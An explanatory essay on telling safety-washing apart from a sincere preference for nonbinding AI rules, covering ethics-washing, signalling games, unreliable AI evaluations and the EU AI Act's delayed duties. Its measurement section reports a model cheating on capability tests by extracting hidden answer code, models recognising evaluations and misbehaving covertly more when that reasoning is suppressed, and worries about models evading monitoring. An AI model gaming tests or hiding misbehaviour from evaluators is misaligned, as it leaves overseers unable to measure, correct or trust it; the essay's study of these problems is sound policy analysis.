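# Telling safety-washing apart from a principled preference for flexible AI rules

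## What is being told apart, and why do the two look alike?

Since the late 2010s, governments and technology companies have made many public promises about artificial intelligence in ethical principles, summit declarations and company safety policies. Some of these promises name things AI must never do or be used for. Few are legally binding, and some of the governments and companies behind them resist laws and treaties that would make them so. Critics call that combination safety-washing. Those who resist tend to call it prudence, arguing that the technology is changing and that a rule made law today may do more harm than good. Each description probably fits some of them, but it is hard to tell which fits a given company or state.

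A government might sign a declaration against AI systems that can copy themselves onto other computers without human permission, then argue against a treaty with the same prohibition when other states propose one a year later. It may object because the declaration already gave it what it wanted. Newspapers reported that it had joined the responsible states, and its domestic AI industry did not have to change any plans, whereas a treaty would bring inspectors. But the government may also sincerely support the prohibition. Its technical advisers may have warned that nobody can yet test reliably for the behaviour, that the draft definition would cover ordinary backup software, or that no agency has the staff to check compliance. On that view, a treaty would lock in a bad rule, and a declaration that states can easily revise is the better tool for now.

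In either case, an observer in the conference hall sees the same signature and hears the same speech. The same puzzle arises with a company instead of a government, a summit pledge instead of a declaration, and a bill in a national parliament instead of a treaty.

### The terms

A *binding rule* is a rule in a statute or treaty whose breach can have legal consequences. A *nonbinding commitment* is a public promise or declaration whose breach can at most damage the reputation of whoever made it. The same prohibition can take either form. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of social scoring, which means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them accordingly. The EU AI Act bans public social scoring by law. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI also calls for a prohibition,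 but doesn't require states to enact one.

A *red line* is a use or behaviour of AI that a rule or promise forbids outright, whatever its benefits. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition that two civil-society organisations launched in September 2025, similarly defines red lines as prohibitions on whatever is "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Red lines on use restrain people, such as police forces that might want AI for mass surveillance, while red lines on behaviour restrain the design of the system, which must refuse, for example, to help with a biological weapon even when a user instructs it to. Some commitments treated as red lines are softer. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, leading companies pledged to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", which leaves room for judgement about safeguards that an outright prohibition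 would not.

*Safety-washing* means endorsing safety commitments for the reputation they bring while working to avoid being constrained by them. A *principled preference for flexibility* means opposing binding rules out of a sincere belief that nonbinding ones would work better at present. The two look alike because both involve promising safety and refusing binding rules, and only the reason differs. Neither definition depends on whether the binding rule would be a good one, so a safety-washer may oppose a bad rule and a sincere sceptic may oppose a good one.

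Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word in a sense that has little to do with law, for gains in general capability that developers present as gains in safety. They scored chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, reduced those scores to a single measure of general ability, and checked how closely common safety benchmarks tracked it. MT-Bench, a conversation test used to measure alignment with human preferences, correlated with general ability at 78.7%. A company could therefore improve its "alignment" score by training a larger model, without any intention to deceive. The definition above is closer to the reputational sense in *Beware safety-washing*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about companies that mislead people into thinking that safety is a high priority for them, but it adds resistance to enforceable rules.

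### The older charge of ethics-washing

The suspicion is older than the word "safety-washing". Environmentalists used "greenwashing" to describe hotels that saved on laundry by asking guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake, and writers on technology had adapted the term by 2018. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that companies and governments often treated debates about ethics as an easy alternative to regulation.

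The charge was made against the European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published in April 2019. A group of 52 experts had worked on the text for nine months. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reported that the final version omitted the expressions "red lines" and "non-negotiable" and referred instead to "tensions" to weigh. It counted 26 representatives of companies and industry associations in the group, and four experts in ethics. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had already complained in a slide presentation, *AI at the service of society* (2019), that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that industry dominated the guidelines. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, agreed with his talk of "ethical white-washing"; the two men had worked together on passages that were left out of the final text. Yet in *"Ethics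 washing" made in Europe*, an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished in part, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject.

Company representatives might strike out red lines to protect their employers, or because they know from their own work how hard such lines are to draw. With half the committee from industry, the deletion was likely under either explanation, so we can't infer the motive from the committee's makeup.

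The philosopher Luciano Floridi divided the general charge into several malpractices. The closest to safety-washing is what he called "ethics lobbying", in which an actor exploits self-regulation to delay, weaken or replace good and necessary legislation. To show that a company is guilty of ethics lobbying under this definition, a critic must first show that the legislation was good and necessary, which a sincere opponent disputes. A definition based on the actor's reasons doesn't require settling that dispute, but it makes the charge harder to prove. Floridi also thought that the suspicion itself does harm, because it discredits honest self-regulation along with the dishonest kind.

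Others worried that the accusation would be overused. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, named the opposite error, in which critics dismiss ethics itself because companies have misused it. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* had a similar worry about the newer term. The commenter argued that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so "safety-washing" could be used to attack anyone who favours a different one. The post's author conceded the point but doubted that the right answers on climate or animal welfare were as clear as the commenter assumed.

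### Sincere signers, strategic signers and false negatives

The same problem arose decades earlier with human rights treaties. Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, sorts governments into three groups. *Sincere ratifiers* value a treaty's content and expect to comply. *Strategic ratifiers* join because other countries are joining and they want to avoid criticism, gambling that the burdens of compliance will come late or never. *False negatives* support the treaty's principles but do not ratify it. Her recurring example is the United States, which has not ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women despite fairly strong protection of women's rights in its own law.

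She explains false negatives mainly by the difficulties and risks that ratification brings at home. A legislature may demand a supermajority, states or provinces may guard their powers, and judges may read the treaty in ways the government cannot foresee. Michael Duffy, Australia's attorney general, raised the worry about judges in 1992 when he explained why his country had been so slow to ratify the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He complained that courts had given some treaty terms very broad meanings, and said "it is important that governments assume burdens that are known". A similar worry applies to AI, where a legal definition of forbidden systems might come to cover things its drafters never had in mind.

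From the outside, such governments can be hard to distinguish from those with something to hide. In the working paper *Why Commit?*, Simmons discusses political scientist Andrew Moravcsik's research on the human rights negotiations of the mid-twentieth century. Britain opposed a binding European human rights regime even though it would hardly have constrained British practice. During the negotiation of the Covenant, the United States and Britain sided with the Soviet Union, China, South Africa and Iran against compulsory, enforceable commitments. A tally of positions would have grouped established democracies with authoritarian states.

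Simmons's typology needs adjusting to fit AI pledges because it covers only one decision, whether to ratify a treaty. The government in the opening example makes two decisions, accepting a nonbinding text and rejecting a binding one with the same content.

| Actor | Nonbinding pledge | Binding rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere supporter of both | Signs | Accepts | Values the content and can live with enforcement |
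| Safety-washer | Signs | Resists | Wants the reputation without the constraint |
| Holder of a principled preference for flexibility | Signs | Resists | Values the content and thinks a binding rule would work worse for now |

The safety-washer is a strategic signer of the pledge. Someone with a principled preference for flexible rules signs the pledge sincerely but is what Simmons calls a false negative on the treaty. That label fits imperfectly. Most of these false negatives stay out because ratifying would cause them difficulties at home, and they may not object to the rule itself. A principled preference for flexibility includes a claim that the rule would work badly, which other people can examine.

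Pledges also attract strategic signers more than treaties do. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway had proposed that states ratify human rights treaties because it lets them express support without giving anything up. Simmons replies that if this were so, every state would ratify immediately, but ratification is slow. The Covenant needed ten years to collect the 35 ratifications that brought it into force. All 193 UNESCO member states did adopt its AI Recommendation, which one would expect if they gave nothing up by adopting it, but equally if every government really did object to social scoring.

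### Cheap talk, costly signals and a worked example

Game theorists call a statement *cheap talk* when its speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A *costly signal* is an act that an insincere actor would lose too much by imitating. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, borrows an illustration from biology. Some gazelles jump high when they see a predator, which is good evidence of agility because a clumsy animal could not do it. Poisonous frogs signal that they are poisonous with bright colours, but this is weaker evidence because harmless frogs have bright colours too.

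The same reasoning applies to signatures, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an actor gains 10 units of reputation by signing a red-lines pledge. A principled actor gives up the equivalent of 4 units by honouring it, since it had little wish to do the forbidden thing, while a safety-washer gives up 15, since its plans depend on doing it. Either actor loses 30 if it is caught breaking the pledge.

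| Choice | Principled actor | Safety-washer |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Sign and honour | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Sign and break, 10% chance of being caught | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Sign and break, 60% chance of being caught | 10 − 18 = −8 | 10 − 18 = −8 |

At a 10% chance of being caught, the safety-washer signs, breaks its word and gains 7 on average. The principled actor signs, keeps its word and gains 6. On these figures alone, it too would gain 1 more by cheating, but it counts as principled because it will not break a promise it believes in for that amount. Since both sign, an observer cannot tell them apart by their signatures. The signature is close to cheap talk, though not quite, because a breach carries an expected loss of 3.

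If the chance of being caught is 60%, the safety-washer loses 5 if it signs and complies, and 8 if it signs and cheats, so it doesn't sign. The principled actor still gains 6 by signing, so it signs, and the signature has become a costly signal. The safety-washer stops signing once the chance of being caught passes one in three, where the expected penalty (30 × 1/3) equals the 10 that the signature is worth.

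In general, let *R* be the reputational reward for signing, *c* the loss from honouring the pledge, *p* the chance that a breach is caught and *F* the loss if it is. The signature separates the two actors when *R* is larger than the principled actor's *c* but smaller than both the safety-washer's *c* and *p* × *F*. If *R* rises from 10 to 16 in the 60% case, the safety-washer can sign, comply and still gain 1. An observer would again learn nothing about motive from the signature, but neither actor would break the pledge.

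All this depends on the safety-washer's own estimate of its chances, which may be wrong. A commitment that seems to carry no risk when it is signed can later have serious consequences. Chile ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1988 under Augusto Pinochet. Simmons quotes his human rights adviser as later saying that "it never occurred to us" that anyone would use the convention to detain Pinochet.

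A treaty or statute will usually raise both the chance of detection and the penalty for a breach, so critics conclude that anyone who resists one is safety-washing. With the numbers above they would be right, because the principled actor gains 6 under weak and strong enforcement alike and has no reason to object. But the inference fails if the binding version also burdens the principled actor. Suppose the treaty's definition is so loose that a court might forbid harmless products, and the principled actor expects to lose 7 as a result. Its gain of 6 becomes a loss of 1, so it stays out too. It is now a false negative in Simmons's sense, and its opposition looks just like the safety-washer's. Much of the argument over flexible rules is about whether such burdens are real: whether AI is too poorly measured for binding rules, whether definitions would go out of date, and whether regulators could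 enforce them.

Rosenstock argues that when two actors state the same ethical commitment and only one means it, nobody can tell them apart by intention, because nobody can observe intentions. Observers can instead look for acts that are hard for a dishonest actor but feasible for an honest one. Turning down money may be such an act. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the AI company Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. But an insincere company might also have refused if it expected the publicity to be worth more than the money, so the dollar figure alone cannot show that the commitment was sincere.

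### Mixed motives, and arguments from interested parties

Real organisations, unlike the actors in the example, seldom have a single motive. For example, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a petition for governments to agree on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Its individual signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton. None of their employers appeared on the list of signatory organisations in July 2026, although the Chinese developer Z.ai did. The three signatures are evidence of what those people want, but poor evidence of what their employers will do. If a company lobbied against an enforceable agreement, this would not make its chief scientist a hypocrite for signing the call.

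Rosenstock points out that the staff who write a company's ethical principles may be reporting their intentions honestly, yet the document can still be useless as a guide to the company's behaviour, because nothing inside the company or in its market holds it to the text. Governments can be divided in similar ways. A foreign ministry may want a treaty that the defence ministry fears, and the delegation's stated position is a bargain between them. "The motive" of a state or a company is therefore shorthand for whichever considerations would prevail if conviction and convenience conflicted.

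One person can also have both motives. An executive may sincerely believe that a bill is premature and stand to lose if it passes, and may not know how much that prospect influenced the belief.

Self-interest doesn't make an argument wrong either. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* calls for enforceable prohibitions, and the people who wrote it have nothing obvious to gain from delay. Yet it grants that a prohibition on "power-seeking" by AI systems is hard to define precisely enough to test, and that developers of today's language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a given red line. A company lobbyist could make the same two points and conclude that legislation should wait. The paper concludes that developers should carry the burden of proof and redesign their systems if they cannot meet it. The two sides disagree about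 what follows from the facts, and the lobbyist's salary doesn't determine who is right, though it is a reason to check the facts more carefully. As Rosenstock recalls, tobacco and oil companies manufactured doubt about the harm their products did, so an interested party's claim that nobody knows enough yet should be checked independently before anyone relies on it.

### What knowing the motive is good for

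Knowing an actor's motive is mainly useful for predicting what the actor will do once its promise becomes hard to keep, since motive does not determine whether an argument is sound.

Many red lines require no sacrifice at first. A company loses no business by promising not to build a system that it can't build yet, and a state gives up little by renouncing a weapon that its engineers haven't designed. In the worked example, with a 10% chance of being caught, even the safety-washer would keep any promise that cost it less than 3. Both actors could build up years of clean conduct this way, so those years wouldn't prove sincerity. The difference appears when a large customer asks for the forbidden product, or a rival starts selling it, and the cost of keeping the promise rises to 15. The safety-washer then drops or reinterprets the promise. A principled actor also has a limit on the cost it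 will accept, but that limit is higher.

A legislature needs this kind of forecast when deciding whether to rely on voluntary pledges to address a danger. So does a state that holds back its own programme because a rival has promised to do the same. They need it less where a law already makes breaches unprofitable, because even a safety-washer then has reason to comply.

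## Is AI too poorly measured for binding rules?

People who favor waiting until AI can be measured better argue that a court or regulator can enforce a prohibition only if it can tell whether someone has broken it. For many proposed red lines, that requires testing what a model can do or how it tends to behave, and the available tests are unreliable. A regulator that relied on them would punish developers of harmless models and clear developers of dangerous ones. Proponents conclude that companies should start with nonbinding commitments and legislatures should wait for better tests.

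In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit, Peter Wildeford gives a sympathetic account of trying practices voluntarily before codifying them, which shows whether they are workable. Early airlines, for example, adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and US aviation regulators later built on them. To illustrate the danger of bad legislation, he cites the US National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews can take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects.

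Some binding rules can be enforced without testing the model. An investigator enforcing a ban on social scoring looks for records of what a public agency did to people, and the model's abilities hardly matter. Negligence law doesn't need a numerical threshold. As Wildeford explains, courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by looking at what similar companies do. But a negligence suit usually comes after the harm, and some red lines are meant to prevent a model from being built or released. The argument that AI measurement is too immature for binding rules applies mainly to those red lines.

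### What testers found in 2026

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

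METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Scoring it as success gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of these figures robust. The choice of scoring method affects even the ranking of models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

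The test tasks can be faulty too. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, to help track capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved, and reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working code because it lacked a function name that the instructions never mentioned. Such flaws make models look less capable than they are. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, presumably from training data, and this kind of memorisation inflates scores.

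OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. Neither benchmark measures danger directly, but OpenAI says such results inform its decisions about deployment and safety.

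AI is also hard to measure because models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with two co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether 12 models could tell 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 transcripts of ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model rates the evaluation as more test-like about 89% of the time. Because the researchers asked the models directly, they treat these scores as an upper bound on what models would notice unprompted. The scores don't show that a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

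*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model covertly misbehaved more when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less when they introduced such reasoning. The paper defines the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in use. In an invented example, a model schemes against its developers in 5% of tests, which is below the safety limit of 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the model breaches the limit despite passing the test.

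More testing of the same kind would not help. Suppose one model always misbehaves in one of two settings and never in the other, while a second model misbehaves half the time in both. With equal numbers of trials in each setting, both models average 50%, so their averages can't be used to tell them apart.

These findings cast more doubt on legal claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability than on claims that it has one. If testers watch a model produce a working cyberattack, it has that ability, whether or not it recognised the test. A model that doesn't produce one may have held back. Regulators could therefore use tests to catch some violators even if they could not use them to clear anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol shows a limit to this, since a model may succeed by exploiting a bug in the test without having the ability being tested.

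The claim that tests are unreliable is well supported, and it doesn't come only from companies with an interest in delay. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which describes an "evaluation gap" between models' test results before release and their behaviour in the world. In one study it cites, models tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

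### A threshold that a court could not apply

Suppose a statute requires developers to have a licence before releasing any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. A regulator brings a case over GPT-5.6 Sol, and both sides rely on METR's data.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | Result under a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No breach |
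| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Breach on the estimate, but the interval includes legal values |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None published | Breach |

In court, the company would defend the first row, the regulator would defend the third, and METR would say that none of the figures was robust.

The legislature could write a rule for scoring cheating into the statute, but each option has a drawback. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats on hard tasks scores lower than an equally capable model that solves them honestly, so a developer could stay under the limit by leaving the cheating uncorrected. If cheating counts as success, the law may restrict a model that is good only at finding bugs in tests. Discarding attempts that involve cheating removes much of the evidence on long tasks, which is needed to judge whether a model exceeds a 40-hour limit.

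A lower limit of four hours would be easier to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, because all the model's published estimates and intervals lie above four hours under every scoring rule. But it would be unclear whether some weaker models exceeded that limit. METR had earlier estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. That model could therefore exceed a four-hour limit, although METR judged it a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. The legislature would have to choose between a limit too low to single out dangerous models and one too high for the test to measure.

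METR could not produce a usable number, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. A law could also require an expert judgement on all the evidence instead of a single score, but a company accused of a breach could dispute a judgement more easily than a score.

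### Do promises escape the problem?

Poor tests make both voluntary and binding capability thresholds less protective. A company that promises to stop at a threshold needs a test to know when it has reached it. If the test wrongly clears a model, the company will release it, whether the threshold comes from a statute or from its own policy. This weakens the case for starting with promises, which assumes that they can work while tests are poor.

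Voluntary thresholds are easier to change when someone finds a fault in a benchmark. OpenAI could stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified as soon as it lost confidence in them, and could later withdraw its recommendation of the replacement. If a statute had named either benchmark, developers might have had to keep using it until the legislature changed the law. This flexibility is a benefit as long as the company drops tests because they are bad, not because the results are inconvenient.

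AI is also hard to measure partly because outsiders lack access, which binding rules could improve. METR expects alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match its developers' intentions, to matter more as capabilities grow. It warned that models might learn to evade monitoring, and that the absence of such evasion was "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" because checking requires deep access to internal systems. OpenAI shared information about internal incidents and let METR see the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before an answer, but under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warned the public not to rely on the arrangement as formal oversight. A company can withdraw voluntary access when a test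 becomes awkward, so a statute could make this kind of access mandatory.

### Duties that need no capability test

A legislature can impose some duties without knowing how capable a model is. It can require a developer to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, and refrain from punishing employees who raise concerns. To establish a breach, a regulator would ask whether the developer published the plan, whether it left a known incident unreported, or why it dismissed a particular employee. Lawyers would still argue over what counts as a serious incident, but they would not need to measure the model's time horizon to settle it.

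Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures of this kind, and that these generate evidence about capabilities and risks. Someone who objects to binding rules only because too little is known therefore has a reason to welcome these measures. They might still oppose a reporting duty because it would expose trade secrets or burden small firms, but those are different objections that need their own arguments.

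Someone who sincerely believes the immaturity argument can reply that procedural duties entrench bad tests too. If the law requires every safety plan to include results on a named benchmark, developers will train for it, and customers may treat a good score as official approval. The law could avoid some of this by requiring developers to disclose whichever tests they used and the faults they know of, without naming any test. Rules with an updatable annex would also help.

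METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI detected and shared incidents, because this suggested that worse tendencies would also come to light. It said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A law that fined developers for every incident they reported would give them a reason to monitor less, or to train models in ways that hide the evidence. This is a good objection to penalising incidents themselves, but a weaker one to penalising only the failure to report them.

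### The cost of waiting

The British scholar David Collingridge described a general form of this problem in 1980, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, society can control it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and institutions depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Acting early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Their report recommends no particular policy, and the dilemma on its own favours neither side. Still, advocates of delay should account for the harm that may occur in the meantime, and advocates of early law should account for the damage a bad rule could do.

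Wildeford thinks delay is unusually risky for AI. Aviation had decades in which to turn voluntary practice into law, while AI capabilities can change greatly within two or three years. Legislatures have also tended to learn from accidents. Pennsylvania, for example, passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. A much larger catastrophe might leave no chance to try again. He therefore supports voluntary commitments as a first step but expects governments to need stronger measures sooner than they usually would. This argument is more persuasive the more likely one thinks such a catastrophe is. For limited, reversible harms, trial and error remains a reasonable plan.

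### The EU's delayed high-risk duties

The EU faced this choice when it postponed part of its AI Act. The Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment. Many of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies can rely on *harmonised standards*, technical documents that turn the Act's requirements into working practices. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company is presumed to comply with the law if it follows a standard that the Commission has approved and listed in the EU's Official Journal.

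The standards were late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible for them, announced "exceptional and temporary" measures to speed up the work, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Drafts that succeeded at public enquiry could skip the final formal vote. The quality management standard had not yet reached public enquiry. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as adopted on 12 July 2026, three weeks before the duties were originally due, and applicable from 14 October, about ten weeks after that due date.

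Adam Leon Smith, chair of the AIQI Consortium, wrote for the AI Standards Hub that the delay surprised few people involved, and described heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods and participation. An account on Smith's newsletter attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, limited resources, the need for consensus and requirements that existing international work did not cover. Only the last resembles the claim that the science is immature. The others have more to do with the amount of work the standards bodies took on and their shortage of people and time.

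The Commission, which formally proposed postponing the duties, also missed its own deadline of February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that this was the second deadline it had missed. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It gives the need for standards and support as the reason for the new deadlines. The law took effect on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported, and delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products moved to 2 August 2028.

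The standards' lateness doesn't prove that companies on the standards committee slowed its work and then cited the lack of standards as a reason for delay, since honest disagreement in a large committee would also have made them late. A critic who suspects this would need to compare what each company did on the committee, including its comments and votes, with what it told legislators about the timetable. Outsiders may find that hard. The European Ombudsman has dealt with a complaint from an organisation that had pressed the Commission about the transparency of the standards bodies and the mix of experts on the committee.

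The episode partly supports both sides of the argument about timing. The legal deadline put pressure on the standards bodies to finish, and the work might have taken longer under a voluntary scheme. But the law firm CMS reported that several committee members feared the faster procedure would undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC said that where a draft skipped the final vote, they would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. Companies may therefore have to build their compliance systems around a first version that its drafters already expect to revise, which is the kind of entrenchment that opponents of early rules worry about.

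Legislators did not conclude that all binding rules should wait. The same law added two prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, where enforcement doesn't depend on a standard for quality management.

### What a sincere holder would do

A company or government that resists binding rules because measurement is poor should be able to say what measurement would change its mind. "When the science is mature" is too vague, because nobody could show that it had been met. A company might say that it would accept a legal limit on autonomous capability once two independent testers, who had agreed in advance how to treat cheating, obtained estimates within a factor of two of each other. For a rule about behaviour, it could ask for the kind of audit that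 Vishwarupe and colleagues propose, in which testers repeat the same tasks in realistic conditions and report how far the results differ.

A company that makes this argument should also help improve measurement by giving testers money, staff or access to its models. OpenAI's audits contribute to this, and they led the company to publicly withdraw its own recommendation. But a company needs sound benchmarks to develop its products, so it would have reason to publish such audits even if it opposed every binding rule. Giving outside testers access that could produce embarrassing findings, and letting them publish without its approval, would be harder to explain by commercial interest alone.

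The clearest evidence of sincerity comes once the missing measurement exists. A sincere organization then drops this objection, even if it has others. It may raise a new one if researchers discover a new fault, as they did with SWE-Bench Pro. But if it sets a new condition each time testers meet the last one, poor measurement probably wasn't the reason for its opposition. Outsiders will be able to check this in the EU, where companies that said they could not prepare for the high-risk duties without standards will have one for quality management well before December 2027. If those companies ask for another postponement, they should be able to name the standard that is still missing and show what they did to help finish it.

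## Would legal definitions of forbidden AI go out of date?

Even with better tests, legislators would still have to define what they forbid, and AI may change faster than they can update the definition. This problem is often called *ossification*. Legislators need a new bill and a majority to change a statute, and a treaty amendment usually binds only the states that ratify it. Some governments raise the same objection to defining autonomous weapons in a treaty.

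A definition can be too narrow to cover new dangers. A ban on AI designed to develop pathogens, for example, would miss a general chatbot that turned out to be good at it. A definition can also be so broad that it covers harmless work, as a ban on self-copying software might cover backup programs. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of a state AI safety bill, quotes the Congressional Research Service's advice that a definition should be broad enough to apply as AI develops, yet narrow enough that companies know whether the law affects them. Legislators who broaden a definition to cover future systems usually cover more harmless ones too.

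Companies have an obvious reason to complain about a definition that is too broad, because it costs them money, while one that is too narrow leaves them a loophole. A company that opposes a bill because the bill would miss new dangers should therefore be willing to help close the gap.

### Rules, standards and soft law

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes two kinds of legally binding requirement by when their content is decided. A *rule* in his sense specifies what is allowed before people act, like a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A *standard*, like a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards what was allowed.

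Rules take more work to write, because lawmakers must work out the answer in advance. Standards take more work to apply, because people must guess what a court will decide and the court must then decide it. Rules are worth the effort when the same situation recurs often, as it does on roads. Only a few companies train the most powerful AI models, and each new model differs from the last, which favours standards. A standard such as a duty to take reasonable care also goes out of date more slowly than a numerical limit, since a court can interpret it using current knowledge. But the company learns exactly what the duty required only after it has acted. Someone who rejects numerical limits because they will go out of date and standards because they are vague has rejected both ways of writing the law.

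The international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal make a more general case for flexibility in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They call an agreement "hard" to the extent that it is legally binding, is precise, and gives a third party the power to interpret and apply it. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. They argue that when states don't know how an agreement will turn out, soft law lets them learn from experience before committing further.

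Kal Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, distinguishes an agreement's legal form from how much it requires of its members. States may weaken a binding text because they fear breaching it, so they can commit to more in a non-binding pledge than they would in a treaty. Andrew Guzman and Timothy Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, add that states may be unsure whether a current rule will suit them later. Soft law can let one state or a group of states change everyone's expectations without a formal amendment.

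These arguments make a principled preference for flexibility reasonable, but they support nonbinding commitments less than they first appear to. In Abbott and Snidal's account, states can respond to uncertainty by making a text less precise while keeping it binding. In Guzman and Meyer's account, flexibility gives power to whichever states can shift expectations, so weaker states may have good reason to prefer a formal procedure.

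### The EU's missing category

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act based its rules on what a system was used for. Software that screened job applicants would face strict requirements, while a spam filter would not. The draft had no provisions for *general-purpose models*, which can do both tasks and many others.

Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* how legislators closed the gap. His employer, the Future of Life Institute, and others pointed it out in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Slovenian presidency of the Council suggested separate treatment that November. Member states agreed on some duties in late 2022, the Parliament proposed a tiered regime in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version that December. Uuk helped shape these provisions and has an interest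 in presenting them as a success, but his chronology shows that outsiders spotted the gap early.

Legislators also had to avoid covering too much. IAPP's *Europe's rulebook for artificial intelligence takes shape* reports that the definition of AI became narrower because member states feared the Act would cover traditional software. An industry letter on the website of BSA, a software trade association, objected to a 2022 compromise text that would have applied most of the Act's requirements to all general-purpose tools, whatever their risk.

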